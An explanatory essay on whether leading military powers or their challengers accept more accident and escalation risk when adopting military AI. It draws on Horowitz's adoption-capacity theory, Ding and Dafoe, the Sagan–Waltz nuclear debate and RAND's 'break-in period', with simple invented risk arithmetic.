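# Do incumbent powers or challengers take more safety risk when adopting military AI?

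## Incumbents, challengers and the kinds of risk at stake

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) describes three broad uses. AI can steer drones, vehicles and ships without a person at the controls; sift information, as in Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video; and help commanders plan and direct operations. Any of these can fail in ways that kill the wrong people or widen a conflict. A state that fields a system before it knows much about how it behaves generally accepts more of that risk than a state that waits.

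A leading military power has reason to hurry to adopt AI because it wants to stay ahead, and a trailing one because it wants to catch up. Scholars disagree about which is more likely to be careless, and some doubt that military rank matters much.

The answer affects whose behaviour policymakers should worry about first. If most of the danger comes from states trying to catch up, an American official might sensibly concentrate on watching Chinese and Russian programmes and on being able to communicate with Beijing and Moscow in a crisis. If most of it comes from the leading state, the official can best reduce it through the Pentagon's own rules for testing what it buys. If carelessness depends mainly on how closely matched the rivals are, slowing the other side down could increase or reduce the danger, depending on how it changes the gap between them.

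### What makes a state a challenger

An incumbent is a state that leads in military power, today mainly the United States. A challenger is a state that seeks to overtake an incumbent or offset its lead, today mainly China and Russia.

People use the word "challenger" more loosely than this, to mean a state that is weaker overall, one that is behind in a particular technology, or one that dislikes the international order and wants to change it. These traits don't always go together, as the early history of the aircraft carrier shows.

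Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, when it had the world's leading navy. But the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and as Horowitz (2018) recounts, it saw the carrier mainly as a platform for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan were rising naval powers with less invested in the battleship. They started behind Britain in the technology but overtook it because they realized that a carrier was a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. The two rising powers differed in their attitudes to the international order. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. The United States had hosted the conference that wrote the main naval arms treaty of the period and had no wish to abandon it.

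Each meaning of "challenger" suggests a different reason for taking risks. A weak state might gamble on an unproven weapon because it expects to lose without one. A state that is behind in a technology might skip tests to catch up, even if it is otherwise strong. A dissatisfied state might accept a confrontation that a contented one would avoid. In power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, a rising state threatens the peace mainly when it is also unhappy with the existing international order. Evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence for the others. For example, an experiment in which the player who is behind takes more chances is relevant to technological lag but has little bearing on dissatisfaction.

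"Leader" and "laggard" are useful terms for the states ahead and behind in a single technology, whatever their overall power. A challenger can be nearly a leader in a technology. In 2018, for example, Horowitz judged that the United States and China were furthest ahead in AI.

### Counting accidents and escalations

Accident risk is the chance that a system does serious harm nobody intended. Escalation risk is the chance that a system's use or failure starts, widens or intensifies a conflict. The two overlap only in part. A drone crash in a village far from any rival is an accident that probably won't escalate. But a drone swarm can cause escalation without any accident if it performs exactly as intended and this convinces the other side that an invasion has begun.

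A little arithmetic helps to keep apart how reckless a state is and how much danger it creates. Write *N* for the number of times a state uses a system and *p* for the risk per use, meaning the chance of serious failure each time. Then

expected accidents = *N* × *p*.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a large, careful military uses a targeting system 10,000 times a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each time. It should expect one accident a year. A smaller, sloppier military uses a similar system 1,000 times a year with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, so it should expect half an accident a year. Although its risk per use is five times as high, it expects half as many accidents because it uses the system a tenth as often. The chance of at least one accident in the year is about 63% for the careful military and 39% for the sloppy one. The sloppy military would have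 to double its use, to 2,000 times a year, to expect as many accidents as the careful one.

"Who takes more risk?" is therefore two questions, and their answers can be opposite. The relevant measure is *p* for judging which military has the worse safety culture, and *N* × *p* for judging where the next disaster will probably come from.

Escalation needs another term. Let *q* be the chance that somebody answers an accident with force. Then

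expected escalations from accidents = *N* × *p* × *q*.

Suppose the careful military does most of its flying far from its rivals, so that only one accident in a hundred draws a forceful response. That gives 0.01 escalations a year. The sloppy military flies along a disputed border, where one accident in ten draws a forceful response, which gives 0.05 a year. The sloppy military has fewer accidents but is now five times as likely to start a fight by accident. The state that owns the system only partly controls *q*, which depends on where the system operates, but also on how nervous the neighbours are and whether they believe the explanation afterwards.

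The formula leaves out the risk that a system provokes escalation while working as intended, as when a swarm performs perfectly but frightens other states. This risk can matter even if the chance per use is tiny, because nearly all uses succeed. If each of the careful military's 10,000 uses had a one in a million chance of provoking a war while working as intended, that would add 0.01 escalations a year, as many as its accidents cause.

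The sum also gives every accident equal weight, although a false alarm in a nuclear warning system is far more serious than a misidentified truck. It treats *p* as independent for each use, but copies of the same software share the same flaws, so a fleet might run for years without trouble and then have thirty failures in an afternoon. The average could be the same as if the failures were spread out, but the danger of escalation would probably be greater, since a rival can overlook one stray drone more easily than thirty. Finally, outsiders hear about accidents more often than they learn how many times a military used the system without one. They tend to see something close to the total number of accidents and read it as a rate, which makes heavy users look careless.

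### Adoption-capacity theory

The size of *N* depends first on whether a military can adopt a technology at all. Horowitz's influential adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains this for major military innovations. He defines these as large changes in how leading armed forces fight that let them turn resources into power more efficiently. New hardware alone doesn't qualify. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* explains that each innovation has a "demonstration point", when a first user shows the world what it can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states must then respond by trying to adopt the innovation, looking for a way to counter it, allying with a state that has it, or choosing neutrality.

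Horowitz argues that how incumbents and challengers respond to a military innovation depends heavily on how much money and organizational capital it requires, and on whether a given state has enough of both.

Financial intensity, the easier of the two, depends on how much the innovation costs, chiefly per unit, and how far civilian industry already supplies the technology. A stealth bomber is expensive and has no civilian market. Railways were also expensive, but merchants wanted them for shipping goods, so most nineteenth-century European armies could use existing networks. Suicide bombing is the cheapest of Horowitz's cases. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb.

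Organizational capital is a military's ability to change its recruitment, training and doctrine to fit an innovation. The idea comes from research on business. Studies of the semiconductor and disk-drive industries found that large, successful firms do well when a new product improves on what they already make, but often do badly when it requires a different way of working. Their experience blinds them to the new approach and fills the firm with people whose standing depends on the old one. Horowitz thinks armed forces are much the same, and he uses three measures to estimate how well a military will adapt.

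One factor is critical task focus, or how broadly an organization defines its central job. A force that thinks its job is to win wars will find it easier to change methods than one that thinks its job is to fight tank battles. Horowitz's negative example is the US Army in Vietnam, which was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it measured success by body count and struggled to adopt counterinsurgency. The US Marines, by contrast, define their objectives broadly.

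Another is experimentation, meaning how much the organization spends on trying out ideas that might disrupt its existing methods. Horowitz measures this for states with budget data.

The last is organizational age. Older organizations have more layers of decision-making and more people who can block a change. Horowitz measures a state's age from its last regime change or its last defeat in a major war, so an incumbent that keeps winning will count as old.

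Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first state or group that used it. In his theory, a state with more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires should succeed in adopting it, but a state that falls short may try and fail.

Expensive military innovations favour states that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that demand a lot of reorganization give the first user a longer lead, because others find them hard to copy. They also carry a particular danger for incumbents. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a short summary of the book, says they can shift the balance of power towards "smaller and more nimble actors" and make conflict more likely.

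| Money required | Reorganization required | Horowitz's case | Who should gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Carrier warfare | The few rich states that can also reorganize, for a long time |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | States that are already powerful |
| Medium | Medium | Battlefleets | Wealthy states, including newer naval powers |
| Low | High | Suicide terrorism | Young, flexible groups |
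| Low | Low | None | Almost anyone, but briefly |

The book has no case for the bottom row, which simply follows from the two rules.

Aircraft carriers are the clearest case of both money and organization hindering adoption. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most countries after the Second World War found it more attractive to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than to acquire their own carrier fleets. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare but failed.

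Nuclear weapons are expensive, but adopting them requires little change in how an army operates. Even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power, and a state can build towards one gradually. Horowitz argues that the expense kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built a bomb preferred to rely on an alliance with the United States. The cost has fallen as knowledge has spread, which has allowed more states to acquire the weapons.

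The dreadnought was so superior to earlier battleships that it devalued existing fleets. This helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

Horowitz includes suicide terrorism partly to show that the theory applies beyond states. Nearly any group could afford the tactic, but it required recruiting and training people in a new way, and established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it. Al-Qaeda had money, volunteers and weapons but very little operational history, and it still had to send people to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

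### How far to trust the theory

The suicide-terrorism case has drawn the most detailed criticism. Horowitz had found, across 233 terrorist groups, that younger groups were more likely to adopt the tactic. Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and concluded that it doesn't support the theory. After Horowitz replied, Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response*, raised several objections to how he had measured age.

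Horowitz counted each group's age back from 2006, whether or not the group still existed then. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year was therefore recorded as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when all such groups knew about the tactic. Those groups may have adopted it because they were flexible, or they may have formed in order to use it. Horowitz answered that what mattered was whether a group predated the tactic's debut in the early 1980s, but this doesn't solve the problem, because groups founded later also spent more of their lives watching others use it.

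Gilli and Gilli's other objection matters more for AI. Horowitz had assumed that every terrorist group had an interest in suicide bombing, so any group that didn't adopt it must have been unable to. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how much a group stood to gain (the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army), the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. They admit that this measure is crude, and Horowitz pointed out that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, not tanks. Still, they are right that not doing something is poor evidence of being unable to do it.

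Two air forces may both have yet to field an autonomous strike drone, one because it can't get the software to work and the other because it is holding back a working system for another year of trials. They look identical in adoption data, but the difference between them is central to assessing safety risk.

The Yale Review of International Studies raises a related worry, that organizational capital is defined so loosely that one could infer it from the outcome, assuming a state had the capacity because it adopted the innovation. Horowitz saw this danger and insisted on measuring capacity as it stood before the innovation appeared. But the measures are rough, and the review's doubt about using age as one of them seems fair, since an old organization may be rigid or may have lasted because it has always adapted well.

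These objections don't refute the broader idea. Gilli and Gilli themselves accept that organizational limits have slowed the spread of drone warfare, and the carrier case doesn't depend on the disputed measure of age among terrorist groups. But the objections do suggest treating adoption capacity as a limit on what states can do, not as an explanation of what they want to do.

### Where AI falls

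Horowitz (2018) describes AI as an enabler, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a submarine. Its demands therefore depend on how a military uses it, so it doesn't fit in any one row of the table.

Military AI systems differ in how much they disrupt the organizations that adopt them. Software that tags objects in drone footage takes over tedious work and threatens nobody important, so Horowitz expects militaries to accept it fairly easily. A system that coordinates large numbers of cheap drones requires new specialists and promotion paths, and it may make the most prestigious jobs look less necessary. He points to the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it without a pilot. The US Navy chose not to develop it into an armed aircraft and bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets instead. Horowitz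 attributes this decision to bureaucratic resistance.

Cost also favours neither side clearly. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, which favours the rich, but running it takes far less, and software is easy to copy. Horowitz describes two possible futures. In one, the most important military AI is similar to commercial AI, so it spreads quickly, nobody keeps a lead for long, and the gap between the United States and its rivals narrows. In the other, the important applications have no civilian counterpart, or need more protection against hacking and jamming than commercial versions offer, so they spread slowly and whoever has them first gains a real advantage. Horowitz thinks the risk of failing to adapt in the second future is highest for the leading military power, because leading powers often believe they are ahead until they find out they aren't.

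Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, take the comparison with electricity more seriously and reach a different conclusion. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when other things change around it. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies produce what they call a general-purpose military transformation. The effects are spread over many applications, from communications to gunnery. Some are indirect, because the technology makes a country's factories more productive, which helps it produce weapons. The effects also take a long time to arrive. The Royal Navy fitted wireless telegraphs to its fleet in 1900 and still had only a patchy global network in 1914.

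How much an incumbent or challenger benefits from a general-purpose technology depends on how well its military can draw on civilian skills and progress. Most uses of such a technology are civilian, so most of the skilled people and most of the progress are too. Ding and Dafoe show that the US Army had trouble keeping its electricians. In the years before 1914, it paid a sergeant in that trade roughly $40 a month, while private industry offered about $100 for similar skills. The army had also wired its coastal forts for direct current, but eventually switched to alternating current because civilian industry had done so and a separate system cost too much to maintain. The military of a country with a weak electrical industry had nothing comparable to draw on.

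Russia ranked among the great powers in 1914, and its military had worked hard to adopt electricity, training scientists and subsidizing firms. It made good electric mines, and in 1904 it pioneered the jamming of enemy radio. But it depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts and had few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans had access to their marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

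To check whether Russia lagged in every technology, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and Russia's Bars class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russia thus lagged badly in one technology and was nearly level in another, which is a good reason not to describe countries as laggards in general.

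The comparison is clever, but it rests on a single case, a limit Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. Much of their evidence on Russian electrification concerns the army, while submarines belonged to the navy, so some of the difference may come from the services rather than the technologies.

If they are right, AI will tend to reinforce the existing military balance wherever the strongest militaries also have the best links to a strong civilian AI sector. This would disadvantage Russia, whose civilian sector they regard as far behind. They also cite weak ties between the military and civilian information-technology sectors in China, but their source is a 2013 book, so that judgement needs newer evidence. They suggest that the slow early phase could last until around the 2050s, but only if AI follows the pace of electricity. That timetable also needs caution, because they were writing in 2022, before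 several years of very rapid progress, and they note evidence that successive general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity.

The two accounts count different things as adoption, so they conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz's scenario of fast spread concerns acquiring the technology, while Ding and Dafoe are interested in absorbing it and say outright that buying one dynamo shouldn't count. AI tools could easily reach dozens of militaries within a few years while the engineers, maintainers and trained operators who make them dependable take decades to build up. In the meantime, many armed forces would own systems they couldn't properly look after, much as the Russians at Tannenberg had radios but no secure way of using them.

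### What the theory leaves out

That possibility is about safety, and adoption-capacity theory explains very little about safety. In the earlier arithmetic, the theory helps predict *N*, the number of uses. A state with money, flexible armed forces and a strong civilian industry should use AI sooner and more widely than a state without them. The theory doesn't predict *p*, the risk per use, or *q*, the chance that an accident is met with force.

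Horowitz (2018) explicitly sets aside "the questions of accidents, hacking, and other ways that systems could go awry" when discussing faster and more accurate image recognition. When he considers how China might gain an edge by being more willing than the United States to let algorithms manage a battle, he adds that this assumes the algorithms work as designed. He does expect operators to use AI only where it is at least as "effective or reliable" as what they already have. The safety risk would be much smaller if that always held for reliability, but a system can easily be more effective and less reliable than the one it replaces, and a commander who fears falling behind may accept that trade-off. Commanders also need to know how reliable a system is, which requires test and evaluation. These are the checks a military makes, before and after a system enters service, on whether it works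 safely, and they take time that competing militaries are short of.

Adoption-capacity theory also does not cover states' appetite for risk. As the Yale Review of International Studies observes, it is not a theory of preferences. Horowitz borrows from innovation research the idea that the first to adopt something new are those most willing to take risks, with the cautious majority following later, but he does not explain which states will be the most willing.

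Organizational capital could raise or lower the risk per use. A military that can readily change its training and recruitment should be better at producing people who understand a new system's weaknesses, and Horowitz says that leading militaries will need staff who can check the quality and reliability of AI. That suggests fewer accidents. But Horowitz also attributes an organization's flexibility partly to having fewer layers of decision and fewer people who can say no. In a slow bureaucracy, some of those people are protecting their careers, but others are safety engineers who have found a fault. A military that removes them all will adopt AI faster, but we can't tell from the theory whether it will also have more accidents.

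## The case that challengers take more risk

Adoption-capacity theory leaves open which states will be most willing to take risks with a new technology. Horowitz (2026) has since proposed an answer for nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that states' choices depend fundamentally on how much they trust their second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States that trust it less are more tempted by risky automation.

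Other arguments that challengers take more risk are based on autocratic government, inexperienced organizations and weak conventional forces. Each trait describes some of America's rivals better than it describes America, but none is quite the same as being a challenger.

### Insecure arsenals

The idea goes back to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). The paper argues that a state sure it can retaliate has little need of risky automation, because it will still have weapons left even if its radars miss an incoming attack. But a state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes of an attack has reason to automate its early warning so that it can react sooner, to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft that can stay airborne longer than crewed ones, or to let machines take over some of the steps before a launch.

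A simple formula shows why security matters so much. Suppose a warning system reports an attack, and let *r* be the chance that the attack is real. Let *M* be the extra harm a state suffers if it fails to react to a real attack, and *F* the harm if it reacts to a false alarm. Reacting looks worthwhile when

*r* × *M* > (1 − *r*) × *F*, which is the same as *r* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *F* is 90. A secure state's *M* might be only 10, because it can retaliate later anyway, so its leaders should wait until they are 90% sure an attack is under way. An insecure state's *M* might also be 90, so its leaders should react once they are 50% sure. Those leaders would want a system that detects faint signs of an attack quickly, and they would accept more false alarms to get it.

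Horowitz and colleagues describe a difference of this kind between American and Chinese officials. The Americans worried most about false alarms, and the Chinese about missing a real attack, partly because they doubted that their early-warning systems could detect a sudden American strike.

This is mainly an argument about escalation risk. A false alarm is an accident, but it is dangerous because leaders might respond to it with nuclear weapons.

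Horowitz (2026) names North Korea "or even Pakistan" as states that might find automation tempting because they see themselves as highly vulnerable. He also names Russia, because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, lists China, North Korea, Pakistan "and perhaps Russia" as states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate.

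These aren't simply lists of challengers. Pakistan's main rival is India, not the United States, and the United States has itself had an insecure arsenal. In *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes American war plans of the mid-1950s that relied on sending bombers to overseas bases, where a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed them. When the Soviet Union developed long-range missiles, the United States built early-warning radars and planned to launch its vulnerable bombers on warning alone.

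One of the radars was at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear weapons circling above it, so that the crew could see whether a dead radio link meant a broken wire or a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at the bombers' headquarters imagined that the plane might crash and set off an accidental explosion, which would have seemed to confirm a Soviet strike.

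This case supports the link between insecurity and risk-taking, but shows that the link applies to incumbents too. By the same reasoning, China should find risky automation less tempting as its arsenal grows.

Horowitz (2026) thinks that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might in theory fully automate its nuclear early warning, but is less likely to do so in practice. Militaries want their systems to work, he argues, and leaders want to control whether a crisis turns nuclear. An algorithm that might start a war by mistake would protect a country poorly. Designers would also have to train a warning system on simulated data, because there are no large records of real nuclear attacks. Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence so far to say confidently how AI will affect nuclear stability.

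Some kinds of automation could make an insecure state less dangerous. If a country with few nuclear weapons could keep some of them on uncrewed aircraft or submarines for months at a time, it would have less reason to fire early for fear of losing them. But accidents would be more likely, because nobody on board could take control if the software failed or somebody hacked it. Horowitz and colleagues mention an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011, giving the Iranian government its technology. Losing a drone that carried a nuclear bomb would be much worse.

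A state with a perfectly secure arsenal might still automate to make its threats more believable. A human leader may shrink from carrying out a suicidal threat, but a computer would carry it out unless programmed not to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested how people react to such threats. They gave British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a story in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries against certain kinds of military action to help. The warnings, assigned at random, were either vague or explicitly threatened nuclear use, with or without an automated launch system.

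People found the explicit threats more credible than the vague ones. All three studies also found some evidence, which Schwartz and Horowitz call "somewhat inconsistent", that automation made nuclear threats more credible or more effective. Members of the public thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the politicians did not. The experiments measured how targets respond to threats, so they don't show which governments would make them. But any nuclear state could have this motive, and some scholars have urged the United States to build an automated retaliation system.

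### Rulers who distrust their soldiers

Horowitz (2026) also argues that autocracies may accept more risk than democracies. Autocrats have to worry that their own armies will overthrow them. Many therefore practise coup-proofing by promoting officers for loyalty and, often, keeping several rival forces so that no single commander can seize power.

Robots offer these regimes another way to protect themselves. A fighter squadron needs pilots, any of whom could turn their weapons on the regime. If the aircraft flew themselves, a few loyal operators in a central command post could direct a much larger force. In a nuclear arsenal, automation could reduce the number of people able to refuse the ruler's order to launch. Horowitz and colleagues had already suggested that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control.

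But autocrats also dislike delegating. A ruler who doesn't trust his generals may not trust a machine or the engineers who programmed it either. Horowitz accepts that this may make autocrats sceptical of AI at first, but he thinks distrust of their own people could eventually lead them to embrace it. He also points out that AI-enabled forces would conflict with the practice of keeping rival military organizations. If a single command post controlled most of the air force, plotters could gain that control by seizing the post.

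Whether an autocrat's reluctance to delegate matters depends on what the machine does. He should like a machine that carries out his orders, because it takes power away from his subordinates, but one that decides for itself when to fire takes power away from him. He might therefore automate the execution of orders but refuse to automate the decision to attack. That would still remove a safeguard, because an officer who can disobey can also stop an order based on a mistake.

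In conventional forces, removing people who could catch an error mostly raises the risk of accidents, but in nuclear forces it also raises the risk of escalation.

This argument, though, depends on a country's type of government, not on whether it is the leading military power or a challenger. Today the main challengers, China and Russia, are autocracies, and the United States is a democracy. But the United States was already a democracy when it was a rising naval power overtaking Britain in aircraft carriers. The evidence is also thin. Horowitz observes that democratic nuclear powers such as the United States, Britain and Israel often describe their trained professionals as the key to their success, but this is little evidence of how they will use machines. He gives no case of an autocrat automating a weapon out of distrust for his soldiers.

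### New nuclear states

Coup-proofing can also make a military less competent, since officers promoted for loyalty may not be good at their jobs. This is one of Sagan's reasons for thinking that new nuclear states will handle their weapons less safely than the old ones did. He debated the point for years with Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. Their debate also bears on whether newcomers are more careless with any dangerous technology.

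Sagan starts from the fact that organizations, not "states", look after nuclear weapons. Organizations follow fixed routines, hide embarrassing mistakes and pursue their own interests. He borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Large nuclear arsenals that are ready to fire have both features.

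Some new nuclear states also can't afford good safety devices. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed in so much uranium that, one said, a rifle bullet could have set it off. Many new nuclear states build their weapons in secret, which protects the programme from outside criticism and rules out full-scale tests. South Africa's engineers judged that their first device could not meet the safety standards they were developing.

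Newcomers also often have less time to check a warning of attack. In the bomber era, the United States and the Soviet Union had hours. This fell to about thirty minutes in the 1960s and to less than ten in the 1970s, when both countries already had years of experience. India and Pakistan share a border, so they had very little time from the start.

A leader who fears a sudden strike may also give junior commanders advance permission to fire. Before the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told officers in charge of chemical and biological missiles to launch them at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On January 28, 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi officer whose telephone line had been cut could have mistaken it for a nuclear strike.

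Political unrest makes all this worse. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese marshal Nie Rongzhen launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China. Sagan writes that Nie knew the risks but thought the nuclear programme needed a public success to protect it from radicals.

Most of these are accident risks, although short warning times and advance permission to fire make an accident more likely to escalate. Weak civilian control adds an escalation risk that doesn't require an accident. Sagan thinks officers are more inclined than civilians to favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. Senior American officers argued for this in the early 1950s, but Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected it. In 1965, Pakistan's military-controlled government attacked India, hoping to take Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up.

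Civilians also had to push the American armed forces into making their nuclear weapons less vulnerable. The navy's leaders were reluctant to pay for missile submarines, which became the least vulnerable part of the arsenal. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s, and Sagan attributes some of the delay to military interests. If civilians can't control the military, its weapons may stay vulnerable for longer, which would prolong the temptation to automate.

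Waltz thinks Sagan overlooks how cautious nuclear weapons make states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981), he writes that the weapons "induce caution, especially in weak states", because a weak state that provokes a nuclear power risks destruction. He argues that new nuclear states have "every incentive" to look after their weapons, to avoid retaliation for a warhead that went astray. They will also have fewer weapons to look after. A small power might need only ten real weapons and ten dummies to deter an attack, and Waltz sees no reason why these should be harder to control than the older powers' first crude bombs were.

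Waltz is also unimpressed by worries about civilian control. He doubted that it was secure in the Soviet Union, and in China the military and civilian branches of government were fused. He argues that generals dislike uncertainty and that nothing is more uncertain than a nuclear war. In *Waltz Responds*, a later reply to Sagan, he mocks the idea that people who once feared strong states should now worry instead about "puny new nuclear states and terrorists".

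Sagan's best evidence against Waltz comes from the United States, which had money, experience and strong civilian control. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody thought about how this might look to the Soviet Union. A few days later, a radar operator inserted a training tape by mistake, and officers received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Sagan finds that the military didn't change the relevant procedures after either incident.

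If a state with every incentive to be careful behaved like this, incentives alone can't guarantee safety. Sagan's inference that states with weaker organizations will do worse seems plausible, but his American cases can't prove it, because they come from a rich, experienced organization with a huge arsenal on alert. He recognizes that size and readiness matter. He recommends that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states, keeping very small arsenals with the components stored apart and civilians in charge of the warheads. So Sagan and Waltz agree that a small arsenal can be easier to keep safe, even for an inexperienced state.

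The lack of a catastrophic accident in the newer nuclear states doesn't prove that they are safe. The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) noted that Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. A country with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster each year would still have about an 82% chance of getting through forty years without one.

The debate applies only partly to military AI. Waltz's reply works best for nuclear command, where a single mistake could destroy the country that makes it. Militaries have no comparable reason to be careful with cheap drones, which they may own by the thousands. Sagan's worry about tight coupling applies better, because automated systems act quickly and leave people less time to intervene.

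Sagan's argument about newness, however, doesn't distinguish today's challengers from incumbents. China and Russia have had nuclear weapons for decades, and every military, including America's, is new to recent AI. China isn't short of money either. Sagan's points about secrecy and the lack of outside checks on the armed forces fit China and Russia best.

### Making up for weaker forces

A state with weaker conventional forces may accept unreliable autonomous weapons because they make up for a lack of numbers or speed. Suppose a country needs to hit 150 targets to stop an invasion (the numbers are invented). It has 40 crewed aircraft that can each attack one target and succeed 95% of the time, so it can expect 38 hits. It could add 300 cheap autonomous drones, of which 60% would hit the right target and 5% would hit something they shouldn't. The drones would add 180 hits, enough to stop the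 invasion, but they would also make 15 mistakes. A country with 200 of the same aircraft can already expect 190 hits, so it doesn't need to accept those mistakes to stop the invasion.

A militarily weaker country that expects to lose without an unreliable AI weapon could choose to use it when a stronger country would not, even if both care equally about civilian deaths. This differs from a gamble by a state that lags in AI, since a country with a small air force may have excellent software.

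Johnson expects cheap drone swarms to become an increasingly attractive way for states to undermine a rival's readiness and resolve. He also suggests that a state facing a superior adversary may hand decisions to machines to frighten that adversary, which can't be sure what the machines will do. Horowitz and colleagues see a similar use for automated nuclear threats, but they doubt that a state could easily make such a threat believable, because software is hard to show to an enemy. They compare the state to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see.

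A weaker state that uses unreliable drones mainly increases the risk of accidents, both because it accepts a higher chance of failure per use and because it uses more drones. Automated threats increase the risk of escalation.

A weak state has some reason to test its drones carefully, because unreliable ones may not work as it hopes. If all 300 drones run the same software, an enemy who finds a way to jam one could stop most of them, and the state would lose its substitute for an air force when it most needed one.

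If cheap autonomous systems do work, adopting them could make nuclear escalation less likely, even though it could also lead to more accidents. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if commercial AI narrows the gap between strong and weak armed forces, a country that can defend itself with drones will have less need to rely on nuclear weapons.

The offsetting argument fits challengers better than the other arguments do, because a challenger is partly defined by its wish to offset an incumbent's lead. But the leading power may also be outnumbered somewhere. Under Eisenhower, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces in Europe. Under Obama, it started the Third Offset strategy, in which autonomous systems were prominent. Johnson likewise expects motivated states to compromise on safety and verification to gain or protect an advantage,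 which covers incumbents as well as challengers.

How weak a challenger feels also depends on what the incumbent does. Horowitz and colleagues warn that if autonomous systems gave a country like the United States a decisive conventional advantage, a nuclear-armed adversary might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. The challenger would then be taking the escalation risk in response to the incumbent's adoption of AI.

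## The case that incumbents take more risk

An incumbent's adoption of AI can be dangerous even if no rival reacts to it. Leading militaries are often the first to field new kinds of systems, and they tend to use them in more places than anyone else. They also have a reason to hurry, because they could lose their lead. People who worry most about incumbents doubt that money and experience make up for these risks.

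### Going first

In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops where nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that the participants disagreed about a great deal but agreed that the riskiest time would come immediately after AI made something new possible, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers or advising leaders on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn call this the break-in period.

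During the break-in period, users haven't yet learned when to distrust the system, so they are more likely to act on its mistakes. Other states don't know what it can do, and may panic about an ability it doesn't have. Geist and Lohn expect that over time errors will become rarer and users will come to understand the system's limits. The system may eventually make fewer mistakes than people would, which would make war less likely.

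A state that goes first has nobody else's mistakes to learn from, while a latecomer can copy what worked and avoid what didn't. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new targeting system causes one accident per 500 uses in its first year, and one per 5,000 after its users have found the main faults. The first military to adopt it, using it 5,000 times a year, should expect ten accidents in the first year and one in each later year. A latecomer that used it as often and had learned everything the first military learned would expect one accident in its first year.

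Real latecomers would learn less than that. Outsiders can see that a drone crashed, but they usually can't see the software fault that caused it. A state that copies or steals the software may copy the fault too. An AI system also depends on the data it learned from, so lessons from one country's system may not apply in a country with different sensors and enemies. Updates can also introduce new faults, so a military that constantly updates its software might never leave the break-in period.

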